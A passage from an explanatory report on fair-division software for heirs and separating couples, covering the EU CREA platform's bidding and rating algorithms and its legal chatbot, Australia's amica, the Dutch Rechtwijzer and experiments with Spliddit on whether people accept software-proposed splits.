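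Language models are also unreliable at predicting what people will accept. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered about dividing ten objects among four pirates. Each question showed one pirate's share and asked whether it was acceptable or whether the pirate would rather swap. The models matched an individual's answers only 55% to 67% of the time, and the more advanced models did no better than the small ones. No model could have matched everyone, because people disagree on such questions, but the models also differed from people in consistent ways. They applied stricter standards of fairness and almost never accepted a swap that would help someone else but leave them worse off, which people sometimes did.

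A proxy might therefore bargain for the better piano when the brother it represents would happily let his sister have it. He should be able to read, in plain language, the list of values the model has drawn up for him and correct it before the program divides anything.

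## Three brothers and six flats: the European CREA platform

The points that heirs assign on Spliddit have no fixed relation to money. But the law in many countries requires the market value of each heir's share to match their entitlement, so a program for actual estates must consider prices as well as preferences. The European Union has funded three projects to build such a program, under the name CREA (Conflict Resolution with Equitative Algorithms). They ran from 2017 to 2019, 2022 to 2024 and 2024 to 2026, and produced a platform for divorcing couples as well as heirs. *Asserting Fairness through AI, Mathematics and Experimental Economics* (Dall'Aglio, Di Cagno and colleagues, 2021) explains how the first project designed its algorithms. *Enhancing Access to Justice via LLMs in the Field of Asset Division* (Giacalone, Hyder-Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes the chatbot that the second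 project added.

### What 36 cases required

The first project's lawyers wrote up 36 real disputes over inheritances, divorces and company liquidations, and its mathematicians worked out what a procedure would need in order to handle them all. The procedure should not leave the outcome to chance, which rules out lotteries like the Winsor grandchildren's. It should allow for unequal entitlements and for debts, keep some assets whole, and provide cash for anyone who needs it. A mediator should also be able to assign an asset in advance, restrict it to certain heirs, or prevent one heir from getting both of two particular assets.

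Dall'Aglio and colleagues recommend leaving child custody out of the calculation. They also wanted a preliminary step to adjust each person's entitlement for what they had added to the shared property, or squandered, while they managed it together. That could matter to an heir who paid for a new roof after the parent's death. The algorithms take the entitlements as given, so people still have to settle them first.

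The project also had to work across different legal systems, so it set aside each country's mandatory rules and dealt only with the rights that people are free to bargain over. A Belgian daughter who thinks her father's will infringes her reserved share would presumably have to resolve that dispute before the program could help her divide the estate.

### Bidding for six flats

In one case, a man owned two buildings in Croatia, one in Zadar, on the coast, and one in Zagreb, the capital. Each had three flats. His sons, A, B and C, inherited equally. A runs a mechanic's workshop on the ground floor in Zagreb and depends on it for his living. B already has a house in Zagreb and wants the two upper flats in Zadar, especially the second-floor flat, which has a sea view. C runs a tourist agency and wants all three flats in Zadar.

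In the bidding procedure, "Name your price", each heir privately divides a virtual budget among the assets. The budget equals the total market value, which the researchers rounded to €630,000. They set the lowest permitted bid at about 20% below market value, because even an unwanted flat is worth money. The brothers never used the program, so the researchers made up bids to fit what each brother wanted. The table gives these bids in thousands of euros.

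| | Zadar, ground | Zadar, first | Zadar, second | Zagreb, ground | Zagreb, first | Zagreb, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | 180 | 120 | 130 | 77 | 80 | 45 |
| A's bids | 170 | 112 | 123 | 100 | 80 | 45 |
| B's bids | 181 | 132 | 156 | 61 | 64 | 36 |
| C's bids | 200 | 129 | 140 | 61 | 64 | 36 |

Like Spliddit, the program looks for the Nash solution, but it measures each heir's utility by his bids. If the heirs are entitled to different fractions of the estate, it raises each heir's utility to the power of his fraction before multiplying the utilities together.

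Here A gets the whole Zagreb building, B gets the second floor in Zadar and C gets the ground floor. B and C share the first-floor flat. If B's share of that flat is x, his utility is 156 + 132x and C's is 200 + 129(1 − x). The product of their utilities is largest when x is about 0.68, so B gets 68% of the flat and C gets 32%.

The published check for envy uses this 68/32 split in some places and a 61/39 split in others. With 68/32 throughout, the brothers value the three shares as follows, in thousands of euros.

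| | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's valuation | **225.0** | 199.2 | 205.8 |
| B's valuation | 161.0 | **245.8** | 223.2 |
| C's valuation | 161.0 | 227.7 | **241.3** |

Each brother values his own share most, so the division is envy-free. Bids show how much a brother wants one flat relative to the other flats, so comparing totals between brothers means little. A might still complain that he got only 225 while B got 245.8, and Dall'Aglio and colleagues recommend keeping the bids private to avoid this argument. However, a suspicious brother then cannot check the calculation.

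As in the Winsor division, the program can also set a price for each flat at which the heirs, spending equal budgets, would choose exactly the shares they received. With €210,000 each, the prices are €174,000, €113,000 and €133,000 for the Zadar flats, from the ground floor up, and €93,500, €74,500 and €42,000 for the Zagreb flats. A's three flats cost €210,000. B buys the second floor in Zadar and has €77,000 left, enough for 68% of the first. C buys the ground floor and spends his last €36,000 on the remaining 32%. A can check these prices against his own bids and see that every flat in Zagreb is worth more to him than its price and every flat in Zadar is worth less.

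A may not like the price of his workshop, which is 21% above its market value. He pays extra because he is attached to his livelihood, like the heir in Knaster's auction who bids extra for her childhood home. At market values, A's share is worth €202,000, B's €211,600 and C's €218,400. An equal third would be €210,667.

### Stars instead of bids

Some heirs would find it easier to rate the flats than to divide €630,000 among them. In the rating procedure, "Price and rate", they give each asset one to five stars, as they might rate a restaurant. Dall’Aglio (2022), in *Fair Division of Goods in the Shadow of Market Values*, converts the stars into utilities with this formula:

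utility = market value × K^(stars − 3)

A three-star rating leaves the market value unchanged. Each star above three multiplies it by K, a number slightly above 1, and each star below three divides it by K. For a five-star asset to be worth 50% more than a one-star asset with the same market value, K has to be about 1.107. A's workshop, with five stars, then counts as €94,300 instead of €77,000.

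The program uses these utilities to find the egalitarian solution, which makes the worst-off heir as well off as possible relative to entitlement. With equal entitlements, the result is normally equitable in the technical sense. For the brothers, the researchers' invented ratings give almost the same result as the bids, except that A also gets about 2% of the first-floor flat in Zadar. B gets about 66% of it and C 32%. (The published table has 64% for B, but the monetary values that accompany it fit 66%.)

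At market values, A now has €204,614, B has €209,197 and C has €218,189. The program can also calculate each brother's rating of his share per euro of market value. A scores 1.79, B 1.56 and C 1.12, the reverse of their order in money. Dall'Aglio proves that this reversal always occurs in the egalitarian solution when entitlements are equal. A mediator can therefore tell A that his share is worth less money but gives him more of what he wanted. A could answer that he gave the workshop five stars because he would be out of work without it.

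The division also depends on K. If K is 1.107, A's part of the first-floor flat comes to about 4.5%, or €5,400. If K is 1.2, so that five stars are worth about twice as much as one, he gets none of it. A therefore benefits from a lower K, which makes the stars count for less, and a mediator who sets K after seeing the ratings is choosing how much A gets. Dall'Aglio suggests asking the heirs how much more a top-rated asset is worth than a bottom-rated one, and averaging their answers if they disagree. In his simulations with four people, the worst-off person's result fell short of the best achievable one by about 2.4% on average when the error in K was less than 0.1, and by 13% when it was between 0.3 and 0.4.

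With three or more heirs, the egalitarian solution can leave someone envious. In one of Dall'Aglio's examples, four people divide four assets with the same market value. Ivo and two others each give five stars to a different asset and two stars to the fourth. Mara gives five stars to all three of their favorites and one star to the fourth asset. One egalitarian solution gives Ivo the unpopular asset and 15% of his favorite, while Mara gets the other 85% and small parts of the other two favorites. Each gets 29% of the total by their own ratings, but Ivo values Mara's share about 11% more than his own.

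The same example shows why the program doesn't limit the total number of stars. If each person had only ten to give, Mara would have to lower her three favorites to three stars each. The program would then give her the asset she wants least and about a tenth of each of the others.

### If the brothers won't share

B and C may not want to own a flat together. If they tell the program to treat all six flats as indivisible, the Nash solution gives B the whole first floor in Zadar and leaves everything else as before. C now envies B, because he values his own share at €200,000 and B's at €269,000. A envies B too, because he values B's two flats at €235,000 and his own three at €225,000. Envy-freeness is guaranteed only when the program can split assets. The design requires the program to check which fairness properties still hold under such a restriction, and to report how far the division falls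 short of the others.

Cash payments would solve the problem here, but B would need to find €39,333. B's flats have a market value of €250,000, A's €202,000 and C's €180,000. If B pays C €30,667 and A €8,667, each brother has exactly a third of the market value. The payments also remove the envy, assuming that each brother values a euro in cash the same as a euro of his bids. C would value his own share at about €230,700 and B's, after the payments, at about €229,700.

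Without cash payments, the brothers could choose a different division of whole flats. A could take his workshop and the first floor in Zadar, B the second floor in Zadar and the first floor in Zagreb, and C the ground floor in Zadar and the second floor in Zagreb. Each would get the flat he wants most. Only A would still envy a brother, because he values C's share €3,000 more than his own. The market values of the shares would also be closer, at €197,000, €210,000 and €225,000. This division is not the Nash solution because the product of the utilities is lower. The main reason is that B loses a flat he wants and gets one he doesn't. A mediator who cares more about reducing envy than about maximizing the product should look at such alternatives before presenting the program's proposal.

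### The cost of exactly equal values

Dall'Aglio uses an example with two people and two assets to show why requiring equal market values from the start can go wrong. A brother and sister inherit a shop and a flat, each worth €100,000. He gives the shop three stars and the flat four, while she gives them two and five. With K at 1.2, the egalitarian solution gives him the shop and 15% of the flat, and her the rest. Each gets about 54% of the total by their own ratings, but his share is worth about €115,000 and hers €85,000.

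If the values must be equal and he gets only the shop, he has 45% by his own ratings, which is less than his entitlement. He can gain only by exchanging part of the shop for an equal part of the flat. He reaches 50% after exchanging half of it, by which point she has also fallen to 50%. They now own half of each asset and are both less satisfied than before.

An egalitarian or Nash solution for n heirs never needs to split more than n − 1 assets. Each split gives the program a fraction it can adjust to make the heirs' shares fair. Requiring the shares to have exactly equal market values adds conditions, so the program needs more fractions to adjust. Dall'Aglio and colleagues report a proof that adding this requirement to either solution always means splitting more assets.

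For the three brothers, the simplest way to equalize market values by adjusting the shared flat would be to give A 7% of it, B 67% and C 26%. This is still envy-free by their bids, but it makes A a third co-owner of a flat he doesn't especially want. It would be easier to keep the 68/32 split and have C pay A €7,733 and B pay A €933.

If the heirs can neither split assets nor pay one another, they have to accept approximate equality. Barman, Ebadian and colleagues prove in *Fair Division with Market Values* that there is always a division that is envy-free up to one good both by the heirs' own valuations and by market value. Stricter versions of the guarantee can fail, one of them with as few as two heirs and seven objects. The basic guarantee is weak for the brothers, because giving B the whole first-floor flat satisfies it by both measures even though C's share is then worth €70,000 less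 than B's on the market.

### Hiding the workshop

All these results assume that the heirs bid or rate honestly. Dall’Aglio and colleagues summarize an analysis of the simplest case, in which two people divide two assets and one of them knows exactly what the other wants. Misreporting could be advantageous under both solutions, but the egalitarian one was easier to exploit.

Say a sister would give a house 60 points and a vineyard 40, and her brother would give them 40 and 60. If both are honest, each gets their favorite. If she reports 55 and 45, the egalitarian solution also gives her 5% of the vineyard, because she appears less satisfied than he is. The Nash solution still gives her only the house, and would give her more only if she pretended to prefer the vineyard. If she reports 45 and 55, she gets the house and 9% of the vineyard under the Nash solution, or 13% under the egalitarian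 one.

The Nash solution loses this advantage when both want the same thing. Suppose she gives the house 60 points and he gives it 70. If she reports 69 instead, her true total rises from 50 points to 56.5 under the Nash solution, but only from 53.8 to 56.8 under the egalitarian one. Families that fight over a childhood home are in this position, so a mediator shouldn't choose the Nash solution just because it is supposed to be harder to manipulate.

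In the Croatian estate, A could gain by hiding how much he needs his workshop. Suppose he bids only €65,000, €67,000 and €38,000 for the Zagreb flats and puts the rest of his budget on Zadar: €182,000 for the ground floor, €130,000 for the first and €148,000 for the second. He still outbids his brothers for everything in Zagreb, so the Nash solution gives him the whole building. Because the Zagreb flats now appear to be worth less to him, he also gets 37% of the first-floor flat in Zadar, worth about €45,000. B's part of that flat falls from 68% to 50% and C's from 32% to 13%. Both still get more than a third of the estate by their own bids, and neither envies anyone.

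The rating procedure is no safer. With K at 1.107, A could raise his share of the first-floor flat from about 4.5% to about 33% by giving the Zadar flats three, four and four stars and the Zagreb flats two each.

Keeping the bids secret wouldn't stop him, because he only needs to know that his brothers prefer Zadar, and they have presumably told him so. The minimum bids do limit how much interest he can hide. He also risks the program giving the workshop to a brother if A bid no more for it than they did.

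### Ten rounds in Rome

The project tested both procedures on students at LUISS University in Rome. They worked in pairs and divided a set of goods in each of ten rounds. The computer showed them the division that each procedure proposed, asked which they preferred and then picked one of the two at random. If both students accepted it, they received those shares. If either refused, the pair went to an imaginary court, which gave each of them half the market value of all the goods, minus a small amount for legal fees.

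The students accepted 94.7% of the divisions, including many from the procedure they had liked less. The Nash solution was preferred by 51.2% and the egalitarian solution by 48.8%, a gap Dall'Aglio considers too small to make either the winner. Women tended to prefer the Nash solution and men the egalitarian one. The researchers had also planned to measure whether going to court damaged the students' trust in others, but too few pairs went to court.

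The high acceptance rate is not very impressive, because refusing usually meant a worse outcome. Both procedures are designed to give each person at least half of the total by their own valuation, whereas the court ignored preferences and charged a fee. Dall'Aglio and colleagues acknowledge that the students seemed unwilling to pay for court, but suggest that the students may also have liked getting proposals from an algorithm. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no human mediator proposed the same divisions.

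The even split between the procedures may also result from the study's design. With two people, both the egalitarian and Nash solutions are envy-free, so the students never had to choose between equal satisfaction and freedom from envy, a choice that a group of three could have faced.

None of the students was dividing a dead parent's property with a brother or sister. A real heir may refuse a good offer out of anger, or because he lives in the house rent-free while the case continues. An heir who cared for the parent may expect a judge to recognize work that isn't counted in the program. Unlike the students, these heirs aren't choosing between an offer and half the market value minus a small fee, and the experiment gives little idea of what they would do.

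### A chatbot that explains the law

The second project's chatbot uses a language model to guide people through the procedure and answer questions about inheritance and divorce law in Belgium, Croatia, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. The original algorithm still computes the proposed split, which the heirs are free to reject. The language model therefore cannot get the brothers' percentages wrong, but it can still give an heir false information about the law.

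To reduce that risk, the developers gave the model a searchable collection of legal texts. When a user asks a question, the model writes a search query for a particular country and subject. The system converts the query into numbers that represent its meaning and returns the passages whose numbers are most similar. The model can then search again or write an answer, and the user sees which sources it used.

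Giacalone and colleagues tested the chatbot on 120 questions, ten for each country and subject. GPT-4 wrote the questions and model answers from the legal texts, and the project's legal experts checked them for errors. GPT-4 then graded the chatbot's replies. For "faithfulness", it broke each reply into separate claims and calculated the proportion that the retrieved passages supported. For "context recall", it measured how much of the model answer those passages covered. These were the scores on inheritance questions:

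| Country | Faithfulness | Context recall |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0.714 | 0.778 |
| Croatia | 0.778 | 0.667 |
| Estonia | 0.875 | 0.556 |
| Italy | 0.625 | 0.778 |
| Lithuania | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| Slovenia | 0.857 | 1.000 |

Across both subjects, faithfulness ranged from 0.571 for Slovenian divorce law to 1.0 for Lithuania. With ten questions in each group, one or two bad replies could change a score considerably, so the ranking of countries means little. Faithfulness also doesn't measure legal accuracy, because a reply can faithfully summarize the wrong article. For Estonian inheritance law, the passages the chatbot found supported most of its claims but covered little more than half of what a complete answer needed.

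A reply that Giacalone and colleagues present as correct has a similar weakness. The question was whether Italy and Lithuania treat the same property as belonging to one spouse personally. The chatbot said yes, and its examples included property owned before the marriage, gifts and inheritances. The Lithuanian passage it retrieved mentions all three, but the Italian passage mentions none. The reply may still be right about Italy, but a widow checking whether her husband's inheritance was his alone could not confirm it from the Italian passage.

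The published scores are for a development version built on Mixtral 8×7B, an open model. That model was slow and unreliable to run, so the developers switched the public website to GPT-3.5 Turbo and dropped the visible step-by-step reasoning. Both models are now several generations old, and a current one would probably do better.

The third project planned to go further by letting people describe their situation and see likely outcomes based on similar past cases. Giacalone and colleagues themselves point out that a person asking for such a legal forecast can supply only one side of the story. If A and C each describe the estate to the chatbot in private, they may get different forecasts, and both may become less willing to compromise.

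### Where CREA3 stands

The University of Zagreb's *Artificial Intelligence, the CREA 2 Project Experience* described the second project's results as "not yet ready for public use". The third project, CREA3, began in November 2024. Its plans included electronic signatures, video hearings, support for people with dyslexia or impaired vision, and tests in all six countries. The project's study of how those countries divide assets also considered obstacles outside the software, such as poor digital infrastructure and resistance to innovation among legal professionals.

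CREA3 held its final conference in Naples on September 24 and 25, 2026, according to the DIKE Research Group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, which has also announced a video tutorial for the platform. CREA3's *Call for Papers* said the conference would present the project's scientific and technological results, and that a journal issue based on the conference was planned for December 31, 2026.

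In *The AI Turn in Asset Division*, Giacalone, Hyder-Rahman and Alofs (2025) call for continuing studies of whether users trust such systems, because they consider acceptance and perceived legitimacy as decisive as accuracy. Such studies would need to include people with an estate to divide. The main target groups listed on the platform's website, CREA III, include five consumer associations and more than 150 lawyers, 50 mediators, 30 notaries, 100 academics and 300 students, but no families in dispute.

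## Software that suggests a property split to couples: Australia's amica and its predecessors

Since 2020, separating couples in Australia have used software called amica to help divide their property, whereas the CREA researchers tested their procedures on students. Amica suggests what percentage each partner should receive when a marriage or other long relationship ends. It is not meant for heirs, but separating couples are the group most like them for whom a public body runs such a service. Like heirs, they have to divide a home, savings and furniture with somebody they have known for years, often while they are upset.

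### Points and percentages

Earlier Australian programs started from what each partner wanted. Bellucci and Zeleznikow described Family_Winner in 2006, and Bellucci presented AssetDivider, a refined version for two people, in 2008. Dall'Aglio and colleagues explain that the partners distribute points to show their preferences, as in Adjusted Winner, but the goods also have a market value. Each partner can then give up something they rated low in return for something they rated high. A mediator also sets a percentage of the total value for AssetDivider to work toward.

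It needs that percentage because two people can get equal points but very different amounts of money. Suppose Kim and Lee own a cottage worth A$200,000 and shares worth A$300,000. Kim gives the cottage 70 points and the shares 30, and Lee does the reverse. If each takes their favorite, both get 70 points, but Kim gets only 40% of the money. If a court would give her 60%, perhaps because the children will live with her, she needs another A$100,000. Moving a third of the shares to her would provide that, leaving her with 80 points and Lee with about 47.

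In this example, the percentage affects the result more than the couple's preferences do, and it can't be inferred from the points. Amica's main task is to supply this percentage.

### What a couple enters and gets back

National Legal Aid, which brings together Australia's legal aid commissions, launched amica in June 2020 with the Legal Services Commission of South Australia, which runs it. The federal government funds amica, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *amica*.

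One partner registers and invites the other, who can refuse. According to amica's *A smart and simple way to separate*, the software considers the length of the relationship, each partner's age, health and earnings, what each contributed, who will look after the children and what each will need. Contributions include caring for children. The partners also list their assets and debts, upload documents and message each other through the site, which monitors the messages for swearing and hostility.

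A sample screen in amica's *Fairly divide up your money and property* shows a suggested split of 45% (A$450,000) for the user and 55% for a former partner called Sam. Sam brought A$4,000 into the relationship and took one to two years off work to look after the children. The user can accept the split and send it to Sam, or change it and explain why. The couple decides what happens to each asset only after agreeing on the percentages. Adjusted Winner and the CREA platform automate that step, but amica leaves it to the couple.

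### Where the percentage comes from

Amica's public explanations list the factors it considers but not how much weight each carries. Accounts of the underlying data also differ. Jake Bonnici of the Legal Services Commission told the news agency AAP that amica draws on decisions in other family court cases (Dudley-Nicholson, *Why more Aussies are letting AI organise their divorce*). At the launch, Legal Futures' *Australia uses AI to help separating couples split assets* described a mixture of how courts usually decide and what similar couples commonly agree. *How online dispute resolution can help you sort out family law issues*, by the law firm MD Law, mentions data provided by legal aid lawyers. According to the sample screen, the split reflects how lawyers would handle a case like the user's.

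A program that learned from settlements could suggest a different split from one that learned from judgments. Suppose judges would give 60% to a parent who gave up work for the children, but most such parents settle for 50% because they are tired of arguing or can't afford a lawyer. A program that learned from settlements would suggest 50% to the next such parent. On A$1 million of property, that is A$100,000 less than a judge would order. A program that learned from judgments would avoid this bias, but its examples would come only from the minority of couples whose cases were decided by a judge.

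Bonnici says that a family lawyer checks the results for error and bias, and that the commission tells both partners within a couple of days if a percentage looks wrong. This is feasible at the present scale of 642 suggestions a year, or about 12 a week. But users may take the figure for a calculation when it also depends on one lawyer's judgment.

### Who can't use it, and what makes an agreement binding

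Amica's *Common questions* tells people not to use the service if they think they may be experiencing family violence. The service is also unsuitable for complex situations and for couples who already have court orders or a case in progress. Jenna Priestly of the Attorney-General's Department told a Senate inquiry in August 2024 that it best suited couples who were still amicable. Amica can't deal with child support, maintenance for a former spouse or orders about a pet.

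Agreeing to a split on amica's site doesn't legally bind the couple. According to amica's *Money and property*, they can record their decision in a property agreement or apply for consent orders. Neither partner can enforce a property agreement, and amica warns that third parties may not accept one, which could matter when a bank has to change a mortgage. Consent orders are enforceable, but the court makes them only if it finds the agreement fair.

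Couples can enter their information in amica for free. Amica charges A$270 plus tax for a property agreement and A$900 plus tax for the consent-order documents. If a couple choose the cheaper option, no judge checks whether the split is fair.

### How many couples finish

The Legal Services Commission of South Australia's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) gives national figures for three years.

| Year | Parties using amica | Suggested property divisions | Property or parenting agreements |
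|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 3,944 | 585 | 339 |
| 2022–23 | 3,430 | 584 | 405 |
| 2023–24 | 3,950 | 642 | 267 |

Suggestions rose by 10% in the last year while agreements fell by a third. Couples may have been less willing to settle, or more of them may have gone straight to consent orders, which the last column doesn't appear to include.

By July 2025, amica had assisted in 15,000 matters, and more than 6,000 users had reached a suggested division, according to the Legal Services Commission of South Australia's *amica secures funding to continue growth* (2025). If that count includes both members of each couple, about 3,000 couples, or one in five, got that far. Amica had also created over 600 property agreements and over 700 sets of consent orders. Most couples choose one or the other, so perhaps 40% of those who saw a suggestion got a property document. The rest may have agreed without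 paying for one, hired lawyers or given up.

Claims about savings need more caution. Amica's *Simplifying the separation process* puts them at more than A$80 million, assuming A$20,000 per person. That matches the 2,000 agreements it reports multiplied by two people and A$20,000. The total includes parenting agreements and assumes every user would otherwise have spent that much, although amica is meant for couples who get along, many of whom would probably have stayed out of court anyway. *Increasing Access to Equitable Justice with Amica, South Australia’s Government Platform* (Dailey, 2025), a promotional case study featuring the commission's chief operating officer, estimates the benefit at A$35 million. It also reports A$5.7 million in federal funding and 1,400 completed agreements, or about A$4,100 of public money per agreement. That is still cheap compared with two lawyers if the agreements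 are good, but the number completed doesn't show whether they are.

### The couple, the weaker partner or the courts?

amica's *Terms of Use* describe it as "a neutral tool" that gives legal advice to neither partner, nor to the two as a couple. But it suggests a split to both partners and, according to Bonnici, stops either from claiming much more than it suggested. Dailey gives 80–20 as an example of a split the system won't allow.

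This can help the weaker partner. Someone whose husband has insisted for years that everything is his may be about to accept 20% when she learns from amica that 45% would be normal. He can't simply respond by demanding 80%. But if amica's suggestion is wrong, the limit will be wrong too. If one partner brought nearly all the property into a short relationship, a very uneven split might be right, and the couple would have to agree on it outside amica.

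The weaker partner is also more likely to be missing information. The terms require "full and frank disclosure", but if Sam's former partner leaves out A$200,000 of savings, Sam's 55% comes to A$550,000 instead of A$660,000. Neither the software nor the lawyer checking the percentage would be likely to catch the omission. An inheritance calculator fails in the same way when a husband doesn't mention his wife's son.

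amica's *Family violence help* explains that a court dividing property can consider the economic effects of violence, for example when it assesses what each partner contributed. The people with the most to gain from this rule shouldn't use the joint service. They can use amicaone, a free version for one partner alone, as can others who aren't ready to involve a former partner. It has been available since January 2023, and by July 2025 it had given more than 11,000 people an estimate, almost twice the number of users who had reached a suggestion on the joint service.

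The Legal Services Commission of South Australia's *amica* lists factors for this version that include the length of the relationship, health, contributions and earnings, but not violence. The estimate may therefore be too low for a woman whose husband controlled all the money. Because she doesn't have to identify herself, a lawyer who noticed the mistake might be unable to tell her.

The organization that offers amica as a neutral tool for both partners also offers amicaone, which helps one of them prepare privately. That is defensible when the other partner is dangerous. In an ordinary separation, each partner might use amicaone first, describe their own contributions generously and expect 55% of the property. They would then start the joint process expecting a total of 110%, so any split amica suggested would disappoint at least one of them.

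Critics mostly worry that people will rely on such tools too much. The University of Newcastle's *People are using artificial intelligence to help sort out their divorce* (2020) grants that amica is convenient and can reduce distress, but warns that its uses are limited and that over-reliance could be a slippery slope. Bell, in *Family Law, Access to Justice, and Automation*, argues more generally that technology may not be able to replace a human family lawyer when the people involved are vulnerable. Erica Mealy, a computer scientist who spoke to AAP, thinks amica could be a reasonable aid to mediation but wants it retrained regularly so that its recommendations keep up with changes in case law.

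A typical couple who are honest with each other probably benefit from amica, since they get a plausible figure for free and can ignore it. An unusual couple get a figure that suits more typical couples. Courts and legal aid bodies benefit from any settlement because it spares them a dispute, even if a 45–55 split should have been 60–40. Amica's operators may well care about the difference, but they report their results in terms of settlements and savings.

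### Why Rechtwijzer closed

Rechtwijzer (roughly "signpost to justice"), the best-known European tool of this kind, closed even though users liked it. It began in 2007 as a Dutch website that guided people through legal problems. The Dutch legal aid board, the Hague institute HiiL and the American software company Modria later partnered to create its divorce platform, which they ended in March 2017.

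The platform didn't suggest a percentage. One partner answered questions about the separation and invited the other to do the same. They then worked through housing, money, children and maintenance, with explanations of the legal rules, and a neutral lawyer reviewed what they had agreed. HiiL, the developer, reports in *Rechtwijzer* that users spent an average of 24.3 hours on this and that over 70% found the process fair to a great or very great extent. Close to 60% of those who started a case got their partner to take part, reached an agreement and had the separation registered. That appears to be far better than amica's record, but amica lets anyone begin for free and so probably attracts more people who are only looking. HiiL concedes that its users had chosen the platform, which makes comparisons with ordinary divorces difficult.

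Without much marketing, Rechtwijzer handled 2% to 3% of Dutch separations, which wasn't enough to sustain it. Legal Futures' *Pioneering ODR platform to rein in ambitions after commercial setback* reported that the partnership broke up for commercial reasons after failing to expand abroad. HiiL had tried to bring the platform to England and British Columbia but struggled to get funding and regulatory approval for a full launch. HiiL blames institutions more than users. Legal aid boards spent 80% to 95% of their budgets on lawyers and had no regular way to pay for anything else. Law firms were too small to invest, and conflict-of-interest rules limited their ability to serve both members of a couple.

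HiiL is explaining its own failure here, so it may be inclined to blame outside causes. It also reports that its team disagreed about how to solve what it calls the submission problem, which is that the other party often won't take part. Some thought only pressure would work, such as a court ruling by default against anyone who stayed away. Others wanted to make the invitation more attractive, and the invited partner paid nothing.

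The idea survived on a smaller scale. The Dutch Legal Aid Board's *Legal Aid in the Netherlands* (2021) lists a successor, uitelkaar.nl, run by the company Justice42. HiiL's *Explore Data of Countries* gives the site's prices as €250 to €500, with subsidies for people on low incomes.

Faster software would not have persuaded reluctant partners to take part. Cochrane (2026), in *AI poised to save separating families millions of dollars*, describes an Ontario study as finding that AI could produce legally accurate and fair outcomes in family disputes, in most cases in under three minutes. That would make legal information much cheaper. But Rechtwijzer's users presumably spent much of their 24 hours working out what they could both accept, and couples would still need to do that after getting a quick answer.

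### From two partners to several heirs

Getting everyone to take part is harder in a larger family. If each person invited to use a program had an 80% chance of accepting, independently of the others, an heir who invited four siblings would get all of them to join only 41% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who invited only their partner. In Germany, a single absent heir can prevent an agreement.

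The calculation also changes when there are more than two heirs. Dall'Aglio and colleagues found that most division methods designed for two people can't be extended to three or more. When amica raises one partner's share from 45% to 50%, the other's falls from 55% to 50%. If a program raises one of three heirs from a third to 40%, it also has to set how much each of the other two gives up. Two of the heirs may then agree on a division between themselves and present it to the third.

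The larger difference is in the purpose of the percentage. A couple usually built up at least part of their property together, and the court has wide discretion to weigh what each of them did and will need. Heirs mostly did nothing to create the estate, and their ages, salaries and health usually don't alter their entitlements. A program that had learned from separations would wrongly treat heirs like former spouses, though its suggestions might look kind. In a couple, giving up earnings to care for someone would count in that person's favor, so the program might suggest 40% of the $1,405,000 estate for the nurse who moved in with her mother, instead of the third her mother planned to leave her. She would receive $562,000, and her brother and sister would get $421,500 each, about $47,000 less than their mother intended.

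Some heirs do have a legal claim based on what they contributed, like the German child who provided long-term care or the English son whose parents promised him the farm. Each claim has its own conditions and needs its own evidence, so a program should present it as a separate question and show the size of the adjustment so that the other heirs can dispute it. If the program includes the adjustment only in an overall percentage, they can't tell what they are being asked to pay for.

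A will also makes it harder to justify a limit like amica's. Amica can treat an 80–20 split as suspicious because it is far from what courts usually order for couples. But a mother may have left her children 80% and 20% on purpose, perhaps for good reasons. Heirs can have their own reasons too. The brother and sister who gave up their shares in return for their mother's care agreed to something more lopsided than 80–20, and software that refused to record their agreement would have stopped them from being generous. It would be more useful for the software to show each of them privately what they were entitled to, confirm that nobody was pressing them to sign, and then let them give up their shares.

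## Experiments on whether people accept a split proposed by software

Amica's figures show how many couples reached an agreement, but not whether they thought the suggested split was fair. Researchers have run experiments on how people react to such proposals, mostly with young adults dividing snacks, chores or imaginary property.

These experiments measure several things that are easy to confuse. An heir may be satisfied with her share but think the procedure unfair, or the reverse. She may accept a division she dislikes because she is tired of arguing, and she may not comply with it in the years after she signs. The 94.7% figure from the students in Rome is the share of divisions they accepted, while the Winsor grandchildren's view that their procedure was equitable is a judgment of fairness.

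### "It's also not fair"

*Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017) describes two experiments at Carnegie Mellon University with Spliddit, the fair-division website created there. In the first, 55 people in groups of two to five used the site to divide one of four things: the rent of an imaginary shared home, its chores, real snacks, or a $10 prize for winning a guessing game. They entered their preferences separately, saw the result and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

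On average, people rated both their own result and the group's at about 5. But 30% rated their own result 4 or less, and 36% rated the group's result 4 or less. Lee and Baykal call these results "less than fair", but 4 is the middle of the scale, so some of these people may have been neutral.

In interviews, about two thirds of the participants said that a fair division should be even in quantity or market value, whatever people preferred. One said, "it's nice that I got more I guess, but it's also not fair." Proving that the division is envy-free doesn't address her objection, because she is complaining on behalf of the others.

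Some participants wanted to give way to people who felt more strongly, were older or had less money. Spliddit has no way to record this, so some entered false preferences to help someone else. That can backfire when heirs divide a fixed number of points among the items. A sister who lowers her points for a ring so that her brother can have it has to put those points on something else, and may take a clock from another sibling who cares about it more.

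Turning preferences into numbers also caused errors. In the chores task, one person might say they would rather cook ten times than dust once, while another who disliked dusting just as much might say only twice. The extreme answer could skew the result for the whole group.

Other participants liked leaving the decision to a computer. Nine thought it fairer because it was objective, and 14 said it could spare people an uncomfortable conversation, such as telling a teammate that they had done less work. That could be a major advantage for siblings who argue whenever they discuss their mother's jewelry.

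### Ten minutes to divide the chores

The second experiment compared Spliddit with ordinary discussion. It involved 103 people in 33 groups, who had to divide kitchen chores and then do them. The chores included mopping the floor, washing 11 dishes and sorting 80 academic papers. Sixteen groups used Spliddit, and 17 had ten minutes to talk.

People who had talked rated the fairness of their own assignment at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.76 for those who had used Spliddit. They also rated the group's result as fairer. Doing the chores didn't change these opinions.

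The interviews suggest that people felt responsible for an assignment they had agreed to. One participant ended up with a hard task but blamed nobody, having volunteered for it. Fourteen people assumed that the others were content because they had agreed too. That assumption isn't always safe, since one quiet participant let the others choose first and took the dishes because that task was left.

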